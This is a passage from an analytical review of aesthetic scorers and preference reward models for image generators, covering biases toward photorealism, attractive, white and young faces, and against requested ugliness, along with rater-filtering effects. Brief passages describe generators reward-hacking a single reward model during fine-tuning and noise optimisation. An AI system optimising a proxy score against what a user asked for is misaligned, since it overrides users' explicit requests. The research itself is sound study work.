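| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" here, a western standard applied to everyone's art. The table only partly supports this. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art comes last. The predictor clearly scores flat pictures higher than objects, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and the museum's departments differ greatly in how many of each they hold. Comparing Persian manuscript paintings with European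 paintings would be a fairer test of cultural bias.

The second collection, WikiArt, avoids much of this problem because it consists mostly of modern western painting. Among its 81,444 images, the median score was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits, 5.87 for landscapes and 4.94 for abstract paintings. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Scores differed even more between artists. Antoine Blanchard and Edouard Cortès both painted French cityscapes, and 168 of Blanchard's 170 works and 208 of Cortès's 214 scored 6.5 or above. Only 1 of Picasso's 762 works did, and none of Dalí's 479. A generator graded on its share of images reaching 6.5 would therefore score far higher by imitating Blanchard than by imitating Picasso.

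Those two cityscape painters distort the genre figures. If WikiArt files all their work under cityscapes, they account for 376 of the 539 cityscapes that reached 6.5. Without them, the share of cityscapes reaching that score would fall from 12% to about 4%, the same as for landscapes.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". That description fits the results for abstract paintings but not all the others. Impressionist works had a slightly higher median score than Realist ones (5.89 against 5.87), woodblock prints scored well, and Dalí's precise paintings of impossible things scored badly. A bias toward conventional views and portraits would explain the results better.

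For the captions, Taylor and colleagues used the 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. For each identity term they calculated pointwise mutual information, which is

log(share of captions with the term among images at 6.5 or above / share among all the images)

A value of zero means the term is equally common in both groups. "Woman" or "women" had the highest value of the terms tested and appeared in 15,706 captions in the top group. Terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were less common there than chance would predict, while terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common. The value for "white" was −0.95, which means the word appeared 39% as often as expected if the logarithm is natural, or 52% if it is base 2.

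Captions are a poor guide to who is in a picture. The word "white" usually refers to a colour, and people who write captions often leave whiteness unmentioned, as Taylor and colleagues point out. Some counts are also very small, with "Latino" and its variants appearing in 26 captions in the top group and "non-binary" in none. Taylor and colleagues attribute the result for women to a "male gaze", but only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that explanation.

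Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, ran a more controlled test, lightening or darkening only the skin in photographs of 210 real faces. The predictor's scores tended to fall with either edit, and changing the rest of the picture by the same amount lowered them about as much. On generated faces, the same edits had suggested a strong preference for darker skin. Xu's test doesn't cover captions or art, but it gives reason to distrust any claim about skin tone based on generated faces alone.

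Most of the audit's comparisons use a threshold of 6.5, but Stable Diffusion's training used 5. Fifteen of the museum's 19 departments have median scores below 5, as do WikiArt's abstract paintings, so more than half the images in each of these groups would have failed the lower threshold too.

### Averages, raters and missing themes

Of the information the predictor loses, what it loses through averaging is the easiest to identify, because AVA includes the full spread of votes, which wasn't used in training. Strong dislikes pull down an average, so the predictor tends to score pictures with a devoted minority below compromises like the middling picture in the earlier 60/40 example. How much that matters depends on the cut-off. The "Faceless" photograph would pass a cut-off of 5 but not 6, so averaging probably removed more from the small high-scoring subsets than from Stable Diffusion's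 training set. A predictor retrained on AVA's full distributions would show that voters were split, but showing which voters liked what would require data linking ratings to raters.

A narrow pool of raters causes a different problem. If all the raters share a taste, their votes agree, and keeping the whole distribution of votes doesn't recover anyone else's preferences. The range of images was also narrow, with contest photographs making up 60% and generated images and logos the rest. An African mask could score low even if no rater disliked African masks, quite possibly because no rater saw one and the predictor extrapolated from photographs. This probably explains most of the museum results, where the highest and lowest departments differ by 1.4 points. The evidence is circumstantial, since Taylor and colleagues did not retrain the predictor on other people's ratings to see whether the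 gap closed.

The low scores for "Fear" and "Despair" come from dropping the theme. Voters judged photographs against a particular brief, but the predictor was trained on their scores as if they were ratings of pictures in general. The scores are about 0.7 points below the midpoint, a smaller gap than the museum one but enough to cross a cut at 5. AVA records every photograph's contest, so the theme can in principle be recovered. Subtracting each contest's average would be a crude fix, because two of the five highest-scoring contests admitted only previous award winners, whose photographs presumably deserved their marks. Giving the predictor the theme as an input would be better.

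WikiArt's abstract paintings could have scored low for any of these reasons. Raters might have disagreed about abstraction, agreed in disliking it, or marked abstract entries down for missing the theme. AVA has a tag for abstract photographs, so its existing votes could help settle which explanation is right.

It is much less clear whether anyone minded. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which artists enjoyed the glitches and strangeness of image generators and criticized the growing realism of newer ones. That shows some discontent with the outputs, but many other things in training could have caused it. CompVis released a version of Stable Diffusion from just before the aesthetic cut, which could be roughly compared with later versions, although those also had more training.

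Nobody outside the companies knows how far current generators depend on this predictor, because developers now say little about their training data. Some rely on human judges for the final selection. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a report on a recent generator, describes annotators who score images for aesthetics, density of information and purity of style. The developers found that annotators undervalued traditional art such as Chinese ink painting and mistook intentional blur for a fault. They then trained the annotators with competition photographs, film stills and commercial photography. This may well stop some ink paintings from being undervalued, but it also teaches the annotators to agree, which removes some of their disagreement before there are any scores to average.

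## Reward models asked to judge deliberately unattractive images

PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS models take the prompt into account, unlike the LAION predictor, so they could in principle reward a gloomy picture when someone asks for one. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using requests for pictures with blur, muddy colours, poor lighting and other qualities that raters usually mark down. A later version, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), is a position paper arguing that following the user's instruction should come before general taste.

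People have good reasons to prefer unattractive images in some contexts. An anti-war image may need to look horrifying, and the Dada artists of the First World War used ugliness on purpose.

### Three hundred requests for flaws

Guo and colleagues drew 300 captions at random from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four qualities, such as clarity, lighting, colour or emotion, from the labelling guide of VisionReward, a reward model that scores many qualities separately. They gave the caption and the guide's descriptions of bad ratings for those qualities to Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model that handles text and images. The model then wrote a new prompt that included those flaws. For example, "A dog on a sofa" might become "a dog on a sofa, badly out of focus, in dull greenish light".

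Ten image generators each made a plain image from the original caption and an altered image from the altered prompt. The reward models scored both images against the altered prompt. A reward model was right if it gave the higher score to the image that Qwen judged a better fit for that prompt, and the researchers dropped ties.

The same language model, Qwen, therefore wrote the prompts and marked the answers. As a check, 18 people labelled a sample of 40, and Qwen agreed with them 92% of the time, excluding ties. The sample was small, and it left out the darkest requests because the researchers had removed images that might upset people.

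### What the reward models chose

The altered image was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs, judging by the accuracy and error figures that Guo and colleagues report. A program that always chose the altered image would score about 90%, so accuracy alone is misleading. The table also includes AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a model's scores favour the altered image more strongly in a pair where that image is right than in a pair where the plain one is. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

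| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS, first version | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

HPSv3 gave the higher score to the wrong image in 62% of pairs. Its AUROC is also below 0.5, so a fixed bonus for tidy pictures does not fully explain its errors. The AUROC figures are less certain than the accuracies because they depend on the small number of pairs in which the plain image was the right choice.

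BLIP, like CLIP, matches images with text. Both did well, so the altered prompts can't have been too complicated for a small model to follow. ImageReward started from BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2 from CLIP, so preference training probably caused some of their errors. The comparison is less direct for HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues built on a different model, Qwen2-VL.

PickScore's result is much less alarming than HPSv3's. GPT-5-Chat, used as a second judge, agreed with Qwen on 85.3% of pairs, almost the same as PickScore's 85.1%. The researchers counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the plain image, which probably lowered its agreement with Qwen. Even so, PickScore's error rate is not much higher than the rate at which two capable judges disagree.

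CLIP's success here also doesn't make it a better reward model. On Ma and colleagues' own test pairs, a larger CLIP model picked the image people preferred 48.6% of the time, which is about chance, while HPSv3 picked it 76.9% of the time. As a replacement for HPSv3, CLIP would be better at judging whether an image follows its prompt but much worse at predicting what people like.

### What the generators made

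Guo and colleagues also used the same prompts to test the generators. They counted a success when Qwen judged that the altered image followed the altered prompt better than the plain image did. In the last column, HPSv3 scores the altered image against the original caption, so a high number means the picture still looks conventionally good.

| Generator | Successes | HPSv3 score of altered image |
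|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 36.3% | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux (Flux Dev tuned to follow prompts) | 59.7% | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | 78.3% | 7.7 |
| SDXL | 71.7% | 4.4 |
| Playground v2.5 | 58.0% | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 68.7% | 10.7 |
| The same, tuned to follow prompts | 72.3% | 6.6 |
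| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 2.7 |

DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev fine-tuned on a pooled reward, gives the clearest evidence of harm. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, a drop far too large to be chance. Asking for flaws lowered DanceFlux's HPSv3 score by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev and 9.4 for Google's Nano Banana. Playground, which the researchers treat as the aesthetic variant of SDXL, also did worse than SDXL.

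Tuning on PickScore had a milder effect. The altered images became much prettier by HPSv3's measure, but the success rate fell by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The success measure is coarse, since an altered image counts as a success even if it is only slightly blurrier than the plain one. The fine-tuned generator may therefore have followed the instructions more weakly without failing outright.

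To test whether DanceFlux was simply unable to generate what the prompt described, Guo and colleagues gave it altered images that Nano Banana had already made successfully, along with the altered prompt. DanceFlux still made the images more conventionally attractive, raising their HPSv3 scores by 3.1 points. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste rather than a general one, raised the scores by 2.2 points.

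Nano Banana's 99% in the table shows that this failure isn't inevitable, even in a polished commercial generator. Google has strong commercial reasons to make the product's pictures attractive, but the generator still produced ugly ones on request. Google doesn't disclose how it trained the generator, so we can't tell from this result whether a pooled reward was absent, weaker or better balanced against instruction-following.

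### Sad faces, real photographs and paintings

In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues had Nano Banana make a picture of a happy person, then edit it to make the person look angry, fearful or sad without changing anything else. Each reward model scored the happy picture and an edited one against a prompt describing the negative emotion. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
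|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

HPSv3 scored the happy face higher in 81% of the tests that asked for an angry one. However, the happy picture was always the original and the unhappy one an edited version. Xu's test of skin tone found that the LAION predictor tended to give photographs lower scores after an edit, whether it lightened or darkened the skin, and HPSv3 could also be penalizing edits. Editing sad faces to look happy would show whether HPSv3 favors happy faces or unedited pictures.

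The generators showed a similar pattern without any editing. When a prompt mentioned the emotion only once among neutral details, DanceFlux usually made a neutral or even cheerful face. On BLIP's measure of how well the picture showed the emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger and 0.61 for happiness, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both.

The researchers also asked image generators for social criticism, including a picture of the horrors of war. DanceFlux produced a clean scene with a warm mood, and HPSv3 gave it 15.0, the highest score among the five generators they show. Nano Banana's more fitting picture got 11.9. Guo and colleagues describe this as a form of "censorship" because optimization removes harsh images whether or not anyone intends it. They chose not to measure the effect because, they argue, nobody can score social criticism objectively. Their evidence therefore consists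 of examples that readers must judge for themselves.

A set of 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects of this kind partly answers the possible objection that language-model prompts produce artificial ugliness no artist would want. On average, HPSv3 scored a clean but wrong image 5.9 points above the real photograph. For that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that more than 99% of people would pick the clean image. A generator fine-tuned at β = 1 would multiply its odds of making the clean one by about 365.

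Paintings also scored badly. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904) 1.73, while Nano Banana's plain images averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The painting scored this low even though the prompt named Fauvism, the movement the painting helped to start. The researchers also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of rated artworks, using factual captions. Some reward models scored these paintings lower than images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

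Low scores for paintings are weaker evidence than low scores for the photographs, because reward models learned mainly from generated images and photographs. Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, may have worsened this imbalance while correcting another bias. They thought the open-source aesthetic predictor strongly preferred oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 images of their own before using it to choose photographs for HPSv3. An old painting may score badly with HPSv3 because it doesn't look like a good photograph. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter to an artist, since a generator optimized on these scores will avoid the style either way. Their warning about outputs is fair, but it doesn't show that raters disliked the paintings.

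### How HPSv3's data lost its disagreements

HPSv3 did worst in these tests. Ma and colleagues, who developed it, had selected much of its training data for agreement. They began with 600 pairs of images judged by 20 professional artists, who agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Prospective raters then had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set.

This test screens out careless people, but also people with different taste. Suppose two careful applicants each take it once, and one shares the accepted view on 90% of pairs and the other on 70%. The first has a 96% chance of passing, and the second 24%.

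The approved raters then judged the new pairs, and Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95 for training. This score can differ from the share of raters who agreed. In one example, eight of nine agreed and the confidence was 0.98. Average agreement across the dataset was 76.5%, so there was plenty of disagreement for the filter to remove.

Filtering pairs by rater agreement can remove most of the evidence of a minority preference. Suppose people split 60/40 between two kinds of picture, nine raters judge each pair, and a pair is kept if at least eight agree. Only about 7% of pairs are kept, and about 95% of those record the majority's choice. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would learn a reward gap of 2.9, when the gap that matches the real split is 0.4. At β = 1, a generator that initially made both kinds equally often would then make the majority's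 kind 95% of the time instead of 60%.

In this example, the filter removes the disagreement before anyone fits a score. Averaging keeps a 60/40 split as a small gap, whereas the filter makes it look almost unanimous. A method that predicts a spread of values, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, could not recover the disagreement after filtering. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each image, but Ma and colleagues added the standard deviation to handle uncertainty and errors in the labels, and treated disagreement mostly as noise.

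The filter covered less of the training data than the description so far suggests, however. HPSv3 learned from 1.52 million pairs, because Ma and colleagues added other datasets to their own:

| Source of pairs | Pairs | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons for HPSv3 | 652,000 | Confidence of at least 0.95 |
| HPS v2 | 250,000 | Chosen with a model trained on a curated set |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | Random |
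| Midjourney users' choices | 150,000 | None described |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | Random |

The confidence filter therefore applied to 43% of the pairs. Another 41% or so came from the last three sources, where minority choices could remain in the data. Nobody has retrained HPSv3 without the filter and repeated the ugliness test, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

A simpler explanation is that HPSv3 learned what its raters were asked to judge. Ma and colleagues told them to weigh fineness of detail, artistry and aesthetics, as well as how closely the image matched the text. A rater following those instructions could properly choose a beautiful picture over one that fitted the prompt better. If so, the developers of image generators are now using HPSv3's score for something other than what its raters were asked to judge.

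### Is "average taste" the right explanation?

Guo and colleagues argue that reward models are aligned to an imaginary average person instead of to the user. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because they tested whether reward models picked the image that fitted the prompt, and reward models mostly learn which image people prefer. The people in the human check were also asked about fit. If most people who read a request for a blurry dog would still choose the sharp one, HPSv3 models average taste well, even though it is bad at measuring whether an image follows the prompt. If most would choose the blurry one, HPSv3 also fails to predict average taste. Showing people the altered prompt and asking which image they would choose would distinguish these possibilities.

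Pooling also can't be the whole cause, because every reward model in the test learned from pooled ratings and their accuracy ranged from 38% to 85%. The HPS models' accuracy fell with each version, from 83.5% to 56.5% and then 38.1%. Who gave the ratings may matter. Pick-a-Pic's users judged images made from their own prompts and knew what they had wanted, while HPS v2's contractors judged images made from other people's prompts. That would fit PickScore's good results, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

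Some biases seem to come from the model underneath the reward. In 2025 Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, reported that reward models based on CLIP and BLIP give richly detailed images lower scores than they deserve. Their explanation starts from how CLIP compares an image v with a text t, which they approximate as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

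Here I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in the text and the image, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Suppose the text contains 1 unit of information and a simple image contains 1.6, of which 0.8 are shared. The score is 0.8/√1.6, or 0.63. A richer image might share 0.9 units but contain 3, because it adds textures and background that aren't in the prompt. It matches the prompt better but scores lower, at 0.9/√3, or 0.52.

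To see the effect in practice, Ba and colleagues rewrote short prompts in more detail and generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. ImageReward's average score fell from 0.955 for the short-prompt images to 0.914 for the detailed ones, while the average scores from PickScore and HPS v2 hardly changed. The average score from the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78. These results support the idea that the penalty comes from matching images to text, but the penalty is very small for some reward models.

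Ba and colleagues also built a set of 360,000 detailed images and compared them with images that Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. PickScore put the detailed image first 75% of the time, HPS v2 72% and ImageReward 58%. They count the remaining results as errors because they assumed that the detailed image was always better, but nobody voted on those comparisons. Their own reward model scored 100%, which may partly mean that it learned to recognize images from newer generators. A separate study gives better support. Its ten annotators preferred images from a generator tuned on Ba and colleagues' image-only reward to those from one tuned on PickScore in 62% of comparisons.

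If people do like the richer pictures, a reward that marks them down fails to reflect average taste. This error is also nearly the opposite of the one Guo and colleagues found. HPSv3 gave too much weight to polish and too little to the prompt, whereas Ba and colleagues blame an excessively literal match with the prompt. Part of their solution is a reward based only on the image. Used alone, that reward could not take into account a request for blur.

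Two studies of inpainting, or filling in a missing part of a picture, found other biases. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated 16 candidates for each gap, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the generator to favour the best. They repeated this with nine reward models and two generators. HPS v2 pushed pictures towards bright light, busy composition and vivid colour, while PickScore made them dimmer, simpler and more muted. In the follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to score these qualities in the finished pictures and in 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data.

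| | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet trained with HPS v2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet trained with PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| Winners minus losers in HPS v2's data | +1.4 | +3.6 | +4.1 |
| Winners minus losers in Pick-a-Pic | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The winning images in HPS v2's data were brighter, busier and more vivid than the losing ones, so that reward model's bias plausibly came from its raters' choices. Pick-a-Pic's winners and losers hardly differed, which could explain why PickScore doesn't favour vivid colour, but not why it favours dim pictures. The differences were also much smaller with the other generator, FLUX.1 Fill, at about 1 point for colour instead of 11.

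Two large pools of ratings produced reward models that favored different images, so "average taste" is too simple a phrase unless you specify whose average it is, on which images and under what instructions. The better reward model also depended on the generator. BrushNet already made vivid pictures, and GPT-4 rated it higher after training with PickScore (82.7) than with HPS v2 (79.9). FLUX.1 Fill made plainer pictures and did slightly better with HPS v2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2).

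Reward models can also share a bias, which makes it hard to notice. As Shen and colleagues gave HPS v2 more candidates and more training data, scores from several other reward models kept rising while GPT-4's ratings fell, which they interpreted as reward hacking. Averaging the rankings of all nine reward models gave steadier results, although Yuan and colleagues later found that the averaged version could still be hacked and proposed a further correction. Averaging can cancel opposite errors, such as biases toward vivid and muted colour, but it can't help someone who asked for muted colour unless the individual models' scores reflect that request.

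### The case for a majority default

When a prompt doesn't specify a look, the developer has to choose one, and the look most people like is a sensible choice. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" probably doesn't want a blurry dog. If the product returned murky pictures to everyone for variety, most customers would be worse off, and the few who wanted them could have asked. Many developers also consider alignment to general preference good for safety and user experience.

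Guo and colleagues accept that a mainstream taste exists statistically, but they object to imposing it on users who have asked for something else. They compare the generator to a machine that sorts pineapples by the flavour most people like and throws away the sour ones, even when a customer has ordered a sour one. On safety, they answer that a picture showing the horrors of war to oppose it isn't unsafe. They also suspect that some defaults protect developers from legal trouble and bad publicity more than they protect users, but their experiments don't test this.

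Their reply is convincing for explicit requests. Because the prompts differ, a generator can give one person a sharp dog and another a blurry dog, and the majority loses nothing. Nano Banana's results suggest this is achievable. The defence is stronger for requests that only hint at a flaw, such as "a snapshot from a 1990s house party". Some people would want harsh flash and red eyes, others a flattering picture with period clothes. The 300 prompts explicitly described the flaws to include, so they don't show how a generator should handle a hint.

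The experiments also don't measure how many people this affects or how much they mind, because a language model, not real users, wrote the requests. The real photographs show that some photographers make such images on purpose, but not how often users ask a generator for them or what users do when it fails to produce them.

Guo and colleagues want developers to let users control how strongly general preference shapes the output. Negative guidance, which steers a generator away from qualities the user lists, such as sharpness or bright colour, is already a partial remedy. It sometimes produced better results than Nano Banana, but only after careful tuning of the list and the settings, which is extra work for the person with the unusual request.

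## Attractive faces in ratings, reward models and generated images

Guo and colleagues found that HPSv3 often preferred a happy face when the prompt asked for an angry one, but their tests started with the finished reward model. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces a preference for attractive faces from raters' rankings to generated images. Most raters seem to share this preference, so it is a useful test of how much of the problem pooling causes.

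### Ranking faces that people thought were fake

Mannering and colleagues recruited participants online and analyzed the answers of 47. Each person ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

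A generation error such as a misshapen eye makes a face less attractive and also lowers the image quality, so rankings of generated faces alone could not show whether people were reacting to attractiveness or quality. Real photographs have no generation errors, so the researchers compared only the two real faces in each set and checked whether each participant ranked the one they found more attractive higher. If people had judged only image quality, attractiveness should have made little difference to this ranking.

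Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, with p-values of 0.0018 and 0.0006. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real association. The link was stronger under the aesthetic wording, with a p-value of 0.028. Participants also tended to favour faces they found trustworthy, though the evidence for that was weaker. This resembles the attractiveness halo effect, people's tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities.

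Only the fidelity result suggests a mistake. People who are asked for an aesthetic preference can reasonably choose the face they like looking at, but an attractive face doesn't make a photograph sharper or more realistic.

The comparison doesn't isolate attractiveness perfectly. None of the real photographs were labeled "blurry" in CelebA-HQ, but they could still differ in lighting, pose and retouching. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to those they had just put first.

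An earlier experiment avoided the second problem by asking about attractiveness first. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues had 145 people rate 109 real faces, then told them that about half the faces were AI-generated and asked which ones. People more often judged attractive faces to be real, although the pattern depended on gender. Attractive faces may therefore score well on "fidelity" because they look more real. But participants saw each face for only half a second, and the paper cites another study in which the more attractive artificial faces seemed less real.

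### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to run contests between real and generated faces, to see how this could affect a leaderboard. In one contest, they took the less attractive real face and the more attractive AI face from each set. The real faces had an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the AI faces 67.9. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning about 67% of votes.

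The reverse comparison paired the more attractive real faces (63.5) with the less attractive AI faces (53.7), and the real faces led by only 12 points. Among participants who ranked by fidelity, the two sets practically tied, even though the real faces were both more attractive and real. These participants apparently had trouble seeing any difference in quality, so attractiveness could easily decide the first comparison. Attractiveness would probably matter less between generators of visibly different quality.

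The researchers picked these pairs to differ in attractiveness, whereas real leaderboards also include landscapes, logos and other images without faces. They present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard. Developers who want a high rank have a reason to exploit this vulnerability, and many already train on human preferences. By the researchers' count, at least 10 of the 18 open-weight generators on Arena's leaderboard in August 2026 had been trained this way.

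### Forty edits to a face

CelebA-HQ labels each photograph for 40 attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "attractive". Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs and used an image editor to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, making 16,000 images. They measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of each edit, using the caption "a photo of a face". The five preference-trained models included MPS, which covers several dimensions of preference. CLIP and the LAION predictor served as controls.

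| Model | Strongest correlation | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive, 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | Attractive, 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive, 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | Attractive, 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes, −0.39 | Wearing necklace, −0.34 |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair, 0.37 | Pointy nose, 0.35 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup, −0.33 | Bushy eyebrows, 0.33 |

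"Attractive" ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, and wasn't in the top five for either control. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, so their preference training probably introduced most of the bias. More detailed captions, written for each image by a language model, usually weakened the correlation with attractiveness but removed it completely only for ImageReward.

An edit that makes a face "more attractive" may also make it younger or smooth away flaws in the image. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs, concentrating on HPSv3 because its training data included real photographs. They used CelebA-HQ and the 5,500 faces in *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which have beauty scores from 1 to 5. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both sets. Attractiveness could therefore account for about 12% of the variation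 in scores, a modest share but enough to decide close comparisons.

The researchers also fitted a LASSO regression, which predicts HPSv3's score from all 40 attributes and drops weaker predictors as a penalty increases. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25. So age, gender or face shape alone, at least as CelebA-HQ labels them, is unlikely to explain the link between attractiveness and the score.

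### Asking for an unattractive face

A correlation doesn't show what happens when a developer optimizes for the score. To test that, Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it makes each picture. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, designed it for generators that turn noise into an image in a single step. At each round, the method updates the noise as follows:

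new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × r(image, prompt)]

The gradient is the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest, and η sets the step size. K discourages noise of an unusual overall size, and λ sets the weight of the reward r.

The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and HPSv2.1 supplied the reward. A separate model predicted each face's attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 5,000 images from the generator PixArt-α, the average prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 rounds. It rose from 0.49 to 0.69 for another generator, SDXL-Turbo, which had followed the prompt less closely at the start.

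PixArt-α could make unattractive faces, because it did so before the optimization. HPSv2.1 received the word "unattractive" in the prompt, so the request wasn't hidden context, but it still gave higher scores to faces that contradicted the request. Guo and colleagues found the same kind of failure with other unconventional requests. In a longer run on PixArt-α, faces became more attractive whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face.

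Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 alone, which is a harsher test than its designers intended. Those designers, Eyring and colleagues, combine HPS v2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP because a single reward model is easier to exploit. The combination might do less damage, because attractiveness affects CLIP and ImageReward scores less.

Fine-tuning the generator itself had a similar effect. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a celebrity-face generator with PickScore. In both, the faces' predicted attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training, and it varied less from face to face. Part of that narrowing occurred because the predictions were approaching the top of the scale.

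### Age, gender and race

After fine-tuning on PickScore, the celebrity-face generator made noticeably younger and more female faces, and faces that had looked non-white often became white. Optimizing the noise with HPSv2.1 also made faces younger and more female. Among 300 faces, an automatic classifier counted 61 that changed from male to female and 3 that changed from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

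Other reward models can push gender the opposite way. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues also used ReNO in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), with one reward model at a time. They started from noise that would produce a person of a chosen race and gender, then optimized it with a prompt that mentioned neither, such as "a photo of a doctor". More than 39% of the women turned into men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP, which has no preference training.

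Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, found a difference even between two versions of HPS. Version 2.0 strongly favoured images of men, while version 2.1 and PickScore slightly favoured images of women. The researchers then fine-tuned a video generator on each of the three and used prompts that specified a person's ethnicity but not their gender. Their measure of gender bias converts into these shares:

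| Video generator | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| Tuned on PickScore | 69% |

HPSv2.1 and PickScore moved this generator closer to an even balance because its images had initially shown far more men than women. A reward's preference for women can therefore make the output more or less varied, depending on the generator's initial balance.

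The shift toward white faces was larger in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests. Optimizing for HPS turned 89% of non-white faces white, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Non-white faces mostly stayed non-white when the optimization lowered the reward instead, so disturbing the noise doesn't explain the shift. CLIP's result suggests that part of the bias existed before any preference training. The evidence from scores is less consistent. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked white faces highest, but Cai and colleagues, using different images, found that HPSv2.0 slightly disfavoured white people.

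### What the instructions asked for

ImageReward's weaker link with attractiveness may come from its annotation rules. Xu and colleagues' software rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores for fidelity and match with the prompt. Pick-a-Pic users were told to click the image they personally preferred. For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues asked for rankings by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and told annotators to put the more appealing, higher-fidelity image first even if another matched the prompt better. Under that rule, as under HPSv3's instructions, annotators could correctly rank an attractive face first for a prompt that asked for an unattractive one.

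Comparing datasets can't prove that the wording caused the difference, because ImageReward also has different annotators, different images and a different underlying model. The rating study is better evidence because it varied the wording while drawing on the same pool of faces, though the fidelity wording only reduced the effect and didn't eliminate it.

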